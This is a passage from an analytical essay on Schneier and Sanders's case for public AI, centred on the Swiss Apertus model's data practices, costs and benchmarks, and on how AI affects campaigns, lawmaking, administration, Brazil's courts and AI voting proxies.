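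The developers used openly available text and tried to respect its owners' wishes. Websites can publish a file called robots.txt that lists what automated collectors should leave alone. Many owners started blocking AI companies only after the companies had copied their pages, so the team also applied the preferences it found in January 2025 to text collected earlier. This removed more than 2.5 million documents, according to Sanders and Schneier.

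The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training text. Throughout training, the model skipped some tokens, chosen by a formula based on the preceding 50 tokens, so it was never trained to reproduce a whole passage. To test this, the researchers planted books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and prompted the model to continue extracts. Its continuations were generally no closer to the originals than they were for books outside its training data. The method failed on 22 of 10,672 passages, and all 22 came from works like the Bible and Shakespeare's plays. The web has many slightly different copies of these works, and each difference changes which tokens the formula skips.

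Hernández-Cano and colleagues released Apertus's weights, its training code, the scripts for reconstructing its data and the hidden instructions they recommend for a chatbot. Anyone with the hardware can therefore run the with-and-without test from the hotel example, but only on their own copy. A travel site could still build its chatbot on Apertus and add an instruction about the Alameda that nobody outside the company would see.

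The main training run for Apertus took about 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one specialised chip running for an hour) and used an estimated 5 gigawatt-hours of hydroelectricity. Experiments brought the total to perhaps 10 million GPU hours. Sanders and Schneier estimate that the computing would cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial prices of $6 to $10 per GPU hour. That excludes salaries for about 20 researchers who worked mainly on Apertus for six months and some 80 people who contributed less.

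The technical report compares the larger Apertus model with others, including OLMo 2 and Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size that Meta had released nine months earlier. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 |
| Programming, ten attempts (HumanEval) | 73.0 | 69.0 | 95.8 |
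| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 |
| Common sense in 31 languages (HellaSwag) | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 |

Llama scored higher than Apertus even on the Swiss team's own test of knowledge about Switzerland, but Apertus was better at translating Romansh, the least spoken of the country's four national languages.

Schneier has described Apertus as about a year behind the best models, which is too generous. Federico Magnolfi, of a Ticino company that uses and recommends Apertus, told Ibrahim (*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026) that it was around two years behind the best American models when it came out. Sanders and Schneier compared its benchmark scores to those of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT when it launched in November 2022.

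The team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. They trained the 70-billion-parameter model on another 2 trillion tokens and added the ability to interpret images, with experimental support for audio, according to Liip's *Apertus 1.5*. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tried the updated model in a service that answers questions about the city. Ibrahim reports that the agency found the model's answers more useful than before, but still too often unsupported by the sources it was given. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027.

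Schneier has also suggested that Apertus may be the first fully ethical AI, and Swissinfo quotes him praising it as made "without economic interests and stolen data". The word "first" has some support, since Sanders and Schneier knew of no other developer that respected opt-outs so thoroughly. "Fully" is harder to defend, because an opt-out system treats silence as permission and, as they acknowledged in February, the project doesn't appear ready to pay the people whose work it uses.

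### Whether a public model can compete

Sanders and Schneier want public AI to put pressure on companies. Their *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) compares it to a public option in health care, a baseline that private services would have to match or beat to win business. But Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says in EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". If customers don't see Apertus as an alternative, companies have little reason to respond to it.

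The two authors offered some evidence that the gap matters less than it seems. They cited an analysis in which people preferred models with much higher scores on knowledge tests only 67% of the time, and inferred that a user might prefer Apertus to GPT-5 in a third of cases. But an average over many pairs of models is an unreliable guide to this pair, and chat is one of the easier tests. Apertus is weaker at programming and multi-step tasks, which agents need to do.

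Apertus has seen modest use. It passed four million downloads in its first year, but Ibrahim warns that downloads don't necessarily mean use, and the project's community lead knew of only about 70 outside deployments. One was in the canton of Ticino, whose migration office needs to translate personal documents without sending them to a company. That need is a good reason to choose Apertus even if a commercial model writes better prose. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, reports that the Swiss company Proton added version 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo, in September 2026, giving the researchers their first direct feedback from everyday use.

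Cost makes catching up difficult. Apertus already takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing, and its community lead acknowledged to Ibrahim that people disagree about this. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood (2024), who works in AI infrastructure, complained that government-minded proposals often describe an industry six months out of date. A public body that needs a year to approve a budget would have the same problem. Sanders and Schneier propose building models that are large enough to be useful without chasing the best scores. Countries could also share these models. Singapore's public SEA-LION project trained its early models from scratch, then switched to adapting open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, and has since adapted Apertus too.

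The hardest objection to answer is probably that those open-weight models are available. They are free, users can write their own instructions for them, and the best are far more capable than Apertus. But they usually lack a record of their training data, which Singapore's team wanted for research, and their makers can stop releasing new versions. These are good reasons for a government to keep the ability to train a model, but weaker reasons for an ordinary user to choose a public one. Apertus itself relied on a corporate model for part of its training. Its developers had Alibaba's Qwen score its answers on controversial questions to teach it a charter of Swiss values.

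A government could also slant a public model for its own purposes. *How to build AI for democracy*, a book extract by Schneier and Sanders, concedes that public bodies can be corrupted but argues that voters can at least remove the people in charge. Elections are slow, though, and someone can change a model's instructions in minutes. Published weights help more, because a new government can't alter copies that people already run. The Apertus scientists protected their model another way, by keeping politicians out of their decisions. Sanders and Schneier see this as a shortcoming because citizens have less say over Apertus than over an electricity or water utility. Apertus is their best example of public AI, but it lacks much of the political accountability that the 2023 definition requires of a public model.

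### Tax, ownership and the 2026 plan

On 8 June 2026, Schneier and Nathan Sanders addressed the wealth and power of AI companies in a reply to Senator Bernie Sanders. The senator had proposed that the government take half the stock of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, with matching votes and board seats. Schneier and his co-author shared these aims but thought a government that profits from a company's growth would be tempted to weaken the rules on it. They pointed to Norway, whose oil holdings, they argued, had held back its climate policy. They preferred to tax AI companies, for instance on data centres' energy use, and to build public AI separately. They wrote that the idea was not to eliminate corporate AI or "to seize it as a public asset".

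Two months later, in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argued for public ownership after all, saying that the government should take over the two companies if they failed financially. The companies' research would go to public bodies like the national laboratories, and their data centres would operate like water or power utilities. Schneier posted the essay on his blog on 14 August and said it had already appeared in *The Guardian*, so the 23 August date on the archive copy can't be the date of first publication.

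The two positions are compatible up to a point. In June they objected to the government holding shares in companies that still pursued profit, and a nationalised laboratory would have no share price to protect. Taking over a leading laboratory would also close the capability gap, which Apertus can't do. But the government would then regulate its own AI service, which would rely on customers' fees to fund its data centres. The government could therefore acquire much the same interest in growth that worried them in Norway's case. They also wrote in August that free models trail the leading companies' models by only a few months. If so, the public would lose less from a collapse than they suggest.

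Schneier and Sanders (2026) addressed their next proposal to the Democrats after the November elections. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation*, published in *The Guardian* on 25 November, called for curbing the power of big technology companies, building AI that works for everyone, and putting people in charge of where it is used. The first part begins with data centres, whose developers would have to match their electricity use with new clean energy and install storage to ease the strain on the grid. States that receive certain federal grants would have to make their cities sign enforceable agreements with developers, including a minimum annual payment for each megawatt-hour used. These measures would make AI companies pay more of their costs, but users still wouldn't know whether a hotel had paid for a recommendation.

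## How AI changes elections, lawmaking, administration and courts

Schneier and Sanders care who builds AI because they expect governments, parties and citizens to delegate much of the work of politics to it. *Rewiring Democracy* starts from the premise that democracy is an information system and examines that work one institution at a time.

### Democracy as an information system

People tell government what they want through votes, letters to legislators and complaints about potholes, and government conveys its decisions through laws, tax bills and court rulings. Much of the work in between is reading, summarising, comparing and writing, which language models can do. The system also discards most of what people think, because a citizen with opinions on a hundred policies can only choose between a few candidates. Schneier, borrowing a phrase, called this limit democracy's "lossy bottleneck".

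Schneier isn't very interested in machines that simply replace people. He looks at how the task changes, along four dimensions:

- speed: trading programs buy and sell shares faster than any person can
- scale: AI could run millions of social media accounts at once
- scope: automated enforcement could reach so many places that some laws become impossible to evade
- sophistication: Go programs have invented strategies that no human player had found

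Schneier argues that a large enough change in degree becomes a change in kind. Every driver sometimes breaks traffic laws, and the police catch very few violations. If cameras caught every one, everyone would drive differently even though the speed limit was the same. He gives no rule for telling when a change has gone this far, but in several of his examples an institution had implicitly depended on a task being slow or expensive. Suing someone, for example, is a serious step partly because it costs so much, and it would stop being one if it were free.

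His 2024 essay covers five areas of democracy. The table draws mainly on that essay and on reviews of the book.

| Area | What AI takes in | What it produces | Who gains power | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns | Voters' questions, polls, donor lists | Messages, chatbots, strategy | Candidates without staff; candidates who can buy an audience | Falsehoods, and promises the candidate never made |
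| Lawmaking | Constituents' letters, existing law | Summaries, draft bills, loopholes | Legislatures over agencies; lobbyists | Wording nobody has read closely |
| Administration | Applications, contracts, records | Eligibility decisions, audits | Agencies and whoever directs them | One error repeated across thousands of people |
| Courts | Filings, evidence, precedents | Briefs, draft orders, rulings | People who can't afford lawyers; bulk litigants | Floods of cases, and rulings people don't accept |
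| Citizen action | Meetings, voting records, forms | Explanations, leads, completed forms | Residents and journalists | False leads, and people who stop paying attention |

### A Japanese party built around software

Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer, ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 and finished fifth with 154,638 votes. In May 2025 he founded a party, Team Mirai ("Team Future"). In the upper house election that July, it won 1.5 million votes (2.6%) and one seat. In the lower house election of February 2026, it won 3.8 million proportional votes (6.7%). Jiji Press' *Table of Seat Tallies in Japan Lower House Election (Final)* (2026) lists the party with 11 of the 465 seats, all of them proportional.

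The party's best-known tool is the Talking Manifesto. A visitor discusses the manifesto with a chatbot, which turns any suggestion into a proposed edit, and the policy team decides whether to accept it. During the 2024 campaign, people had to submit their edits through GitHub, a site mainly for programmers. They made 104 proposals and the campaign accepted 85, according to *Team MIRAI 2025 Various Data* (2025). With the chatbot, the party received 8,559 proposals and accepted 192. It also thanked the people behind another 95 proposals, whose ideas it may have combined with others.

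Acceptances more than doubled, while the acceptance rate fell from 82% to just over 2%. Many of the new proposals were probably duplicates or bad ideas. Still, the chatbot made suggestions easy to write but didn't help the party adopt many more of them, so whoever picks the 192 accepted proposals has a good deal of power.

Once in parliament, Team Mirai used its public subsidy to pay a team of engineers. They released a website that explains bills in plain Japanese and a tool that shows where the party's money comes from and where it goes. Komeito, a rival party, adopted Team Mirai's fact-checking software. It's hard to know how many votes this won, since Team Mirai also promised tax cuts for parents and lower social insurance premiums.

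Campaign chatbots elsewhere may cause more trouble. In *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, Bayar (2026) warns that voters may receive false information or promises that the campaign doesn't endorse. Schneier thought a chatbot's ridiculous policy would be "easily corrected", but that assumes someone notices it. Reporters and opponents who would hear a false promise in a speech may never see one that a chatbot makes privately to a voter who wanted to hear it.

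### Whose power AI enhances

A power-enhancing technology, as Schneier calls AI, could spread power or concentrate it, depending on who uses it and what was holding them back.

Schneier's case for spreading power starts with local politics. *How AI Could Save Democracy Instead of Destroying It* (Toohey, 2025) summarises his argument that most campaigns have small budgets and that AI can help first-time candidates compete. Someone running for a school board usually has no speechwriter, pollster or translator, so even a mediocre leaflet from a chatbot is better than no help. The tools are also cheap. *Entries Tagged "democracy"*, an archive page on Schneier's website, includes an analysis of federal filings in which at least 80 campaigns and committees reported paying OpenAI since 2024. Together they spent about $50,000, an average of roughly $600.

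Schneier and Sanders make the main counterargument themselves, conceding in the book that greater efficiency "especially benefits those with the most resources", a line quoted in *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality*, a December 2025 review on the legal affairs site Lawfare. They also wrote that the internet had hardly reduced the advantages of wealthy candidates, so there was reason to doubt that AI would.

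The 2026 US midterms partly support this pessimism. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI and more than $137 million in spending on them. In 2024 it had found less than $50,000. More than 70% of the videos carried no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). In the Texas Senate race, Ken Paxton's campaign showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech he never gave. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives a later count of $187 million spent promoting these ads, taken from the journalism institute Poynter.

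Wesleyan's figures work out to more than $600,000 per video. A school board candidate could make a similar video for very little money but couldn't afford to put it in front of millions of people. AI spreads power to candidates who lack skill or staff, but it does much less for those who lack the money to buy attention. Where attention must be bought, cheap production may help rich campaigns most, because they can make and test more versions of each ad. Even in a small race, two candidates with the same chatbot gain no advantage over each other, though voters may learn more about both.

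*AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (October 2025), an essay on Schneier's website, predicted that one side would dominate the use of AI and that Republicans seemed the most ready to do so. This was right for advertising: by Wesleyan's count, Republicans were behind 81% of the AI ads and 88% of the spending on them. But ads are the most visible use of AI. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (October 2025) described Republicans as investing much less in campaign technology than Democrats, and warned that the most effective uses of AI might stay hidden until 2027 or later. The spending figures also don't measure how many votes the ads changed.

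### Lawmaking and administration

In November 2023 the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted a law about water meters that ChatGPT had written. The councilman who prompted it told nobody, and his colleagues passed the bill without changing a word. This is good evidence that AI can write a law people will accept, but a short bill about water meters is an easy test.

Schneier expects larger effects from AI's ability to help write detailed laws. Legislatures now tend to write general laws and leave agencies to work out the specifics. With AI, legislators could draft and vote on the specifics themselves, which would shift power away from the executive. Lobbyists could also use AI to write what Schneier calls micro-legislation, the smallest change to a law that matters to somebody, perhaps a single word. Their opponents could use AI to look for such changes, but they would have to check every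 bill.

Robert Diab, a Canadian law professor, doubts that AI can do as much for lawmaking as the authors hope. In a review of the book for the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*, Diab (2026) argues that legislators often leave provisions vague on purpose. Suppose one party wants landlords to make repairs within seven days and another wants sixty, so they settle on "a reasonable time" and let the courts decide. If an AI replaced that phrase with a number, the law would be clearer but would lose its majority. Legislators could still use AI to find vague passages and then choose to keep them.

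In administration, AI could reduce backlogs by working out who is eligible for a benefit, or audit every government contract instead of a sample. Schneier and Sanders discuss Robodebt, an Australian scheme that wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people to repay benefits. Its software, which used no modern AI, spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so people with irregular work appeared to have been overpaid. They respond to such failures by arguing that AI should be compared with existing bureaucracy, which is also opaque and makes mistakes, rather than with a perfect process. That's reasonable for the average error rate, but a faulty system can harm many more people than a bad caseworker, who affects only one caseload.

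The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) raises a different concern, that replacing officials with software can remove the disagreement that helps protect people from tyranny. An official can refuse an order or warn a journalist, but software normally won't. Human resistance doesn't always work, though. Some of the agency's staff objected to Robodebt, and their managers continued with it.

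Governments already use AI widely. Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0*, a summary of the book, describes the thousands of disclosed government uses as probably "only the tip of the iceberg". *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that American election officials need more money, expertise and coordination before they can use AI well or deal with its risks.

### Brazil's courts

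Brazil has one of the world's busiest court systems. Its National Council of Justice counted about 39 million new cases in 2024. The courts closed about 45 million that year and still had about 80 million pending.

Schneier and Sanders used Brazil as an example in a *Guardian* essay in November 2025. Brazilian courts have used AI since at least 2019 to distribute cases, transcribe hearings, spot duplicate filings, group similar cases and draft orders for judges to sign. Judges still make the decisions. In 2025 the Supreme Court's backlog fell to its lowest level in 33 years, which Schneier and Sanders treated as a result of AI. AI may be part of the reason, but the court had also moved many of its rulings to online sessions.

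Lawyers also use AI to prepare filings. The authors reported that new cases had risen by nearly 40% in five years and linked the rise to this use. AI can explain only part of the increase, because a five-year period ending in 2025 starts during the pandemic, when people filed fewer cases, and more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. If AI does make filing much cheaper, the courts will need to keep processing cases faster to stop their backlog from growing.

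Schneier anticipated this problem in *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy* (2023), where he wrote that higher court fees would burden the poor and that the only solution might be an AI working for the court, "which doesn't sound like a great idea". By 2025 he and Sanders thought it inevitable that courts would use AI to sort cases. In a book extract published in The Preamble, they also suggest raising the filing fee as the same person or company files more suits. This is better than a flat increase because a tenant with one complaint would pay little, while a debt collector with ten thousand would pay a lot. But it wouldn't slow a flood of suits from millions of people who each file once.

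### Tip sheets for California's reporters

Many public meetings have no journalist present. In his 2024 essay, Schneier suggested that AI could summarise them and flag politicians who change their positions. CalMatters, a non-profit news organisation in California, has built a similar tool.

CalMatters's Digital Democracy database combines what California's 120 legislators say in hearings with their votes, their bills and the donations they receive. AI searches these records for anomalies, such as a vote that departs from a legislator's earlier position after a large donation, and lists them in tip sheets for reporters to investigate. CalMatters journalists had already used the records in 2024 to examine more than a million votes, and found that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time on average. They often killed bills by not voting, which gave opponents less to use against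 them.

A reporter has to check each tip, because the legislator may have changed position after somebody amended the bill, or the donor may support politicians who already agree with them. The tool is therefore most useful where there are still reporters. This is one of the clearer cases of AI distributing power more widely, because it lets a small newsroom examine records that previously only well-paid lobbyists had time to follow.

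### A proxy that predicts correctly

Schneier takes the idea of democracy as an information system furthest with the political proxy. In 2023 he imagined an AI proxy that could learn a citizen's preferences by listening to them talk and watching what they do. He expected voting by proxy to greatly increase participation but also to disengage people from politics.

Suppose Ana's town is voting on whether to close its main street to cars. She drives to work, complains about parking and has opposed every earlier traffic restriction. Her AI proxy predicts that she will vote no, which matches her opinion today. But if Ana went to the public meeting, she would hear from parents whose children cross that street, and a shopkeeper would propose closing it only during school hours. She would then support the amended plan. If the proxy votes without asking her, it votes for an opinion that she would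 have changed at the meeting.

More data about Ana's past wouldn't fix this, because that data doesn't include the meeting. If everyone sends a proxy, there may be no meeting and nobody to suggest the compromise.

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist who studies automated welfare systems, made this objection to the whole book in *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (*Nature*, 2025), where she argues that preferences are "formed in the process of governance, not just counted". She adds that statistical models work best for people near the average, so a proxy would serve Ana worse if her combination of views were unusual. Farrell and Han, in *AI and Democratic Publics*, find a related weakness in the wider research on using AI to aggregate opinions, which they think makes strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works.

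One possible answer comes from Schneier's 2024 essay, in which he imagined millions of personal AIs debating policy with each other and reaching a consensus. Ana's proxy could then take the shopkeeper's proposal into account and change its vote. The town might reach the same decision as before and close the street, but Ana, who opposed the closure, wouldn't have been persuaded. Diab's criticism applies here, since he argues that democratic institutions also give citizens a place to meet as political equals, and that slow, contentious debate is often a sign that they are working.

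Eubanks's objection holds for a proxy that votes without consulting anyone, but it is weaker against one that explains the measure, tells Ana about the shopkeeper's idea and leaves the vote to her. Most people don't go to public meetings, so the realistic alternative to a proxy may be a hurried guess at the ballot box. Experiments on political persuasion suggest that debate can also change people's minds for the worse. And Eubanks goes too far in claiming that the premise assumes disagreements will disappear once everyone has good information. A system for turning preferences into decisions can let a majority outvote a minority that still disagrees.

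Diab finds a similar problem in the courts. The hypothetical case is an AI that nearly always predicts what a judge would decide and writes good reasons for it. Schneier and Sanders argue that nobody can see inside a judge's head either, and that people mainly want consistent reasons based on valid legal criteria. They would require the court to disclose its use of AI and the criteria, obtain the parties' consent and allow human review. Diab replies that people accept a verdict partly because human beings reached it by moral and social judgement, so these safeguards may not preserve confidence in the courts. How much this matters probably depends on the case, since many people would accept a machine's ruling on a parking fine but not on child custody.

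The Lawfare review makes a more practical complaint, that Schneier and Sanders list products and deployments without judging how well they perform. The Brazilian example has this weakness, because the number of closed cases doesn't measure whether the rulings were right. A judge who signs AI drafts too readily would close more cases but make more mistakes. Schneier and Sanders admit that much of the book is speculation, which excuses the gap for future uses but not for systems that courts have run for years.

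Schneier reproduced all three reviews on his website without a reply, and neither author is known to have answered them directly. He has responded to sceptics in general. In a 2025 interview, Plutopia's *Bruce Schneier*, he said that people confuse the evils of AI with those of the corporations that control it. At the Data & Society event, he warned that people who see only AI's harms won't be able to steer it. Neither remark addresses Eubanks's objection, which would apply equally to a proxy built by a public body.

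### The four-part programme

The book ends with four things that Schneier and Sanders want people to do:

- Reform the AI ecosystem, through regulation and public alternatives to corporate AI.
- Resist harmful uses, such as facial recognition in policing.
- Use AI responsibly in government, which means considering its social effects, weighing risks against benefits and keeping someone accountable.
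- Renovate democracy, with social movements pressing for action on old problems that AI makes worse.

They also set out seven principles for democratic AI, which should be broadly capable, widely available, transparent, meaningfully responsive, actively debiased, reasonably secure and non-exploitative. The Lawfare reviewer objects that adverbs like "reasonably" leave too much room for evasion, and that transparency means little when even engineers can't explain a model's output. The second objection is too strong, because a benefits office can publish its error rates and how it handles appeals without explaining every calculation inside the model.

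Renovating democracy is the broadest of the four tasks and in some ways the most important. A disclosure rule would have required telling Texans that the man with the crayon was not really Talarico, but it would not have limited how much a campaign could spend on showing him to them.
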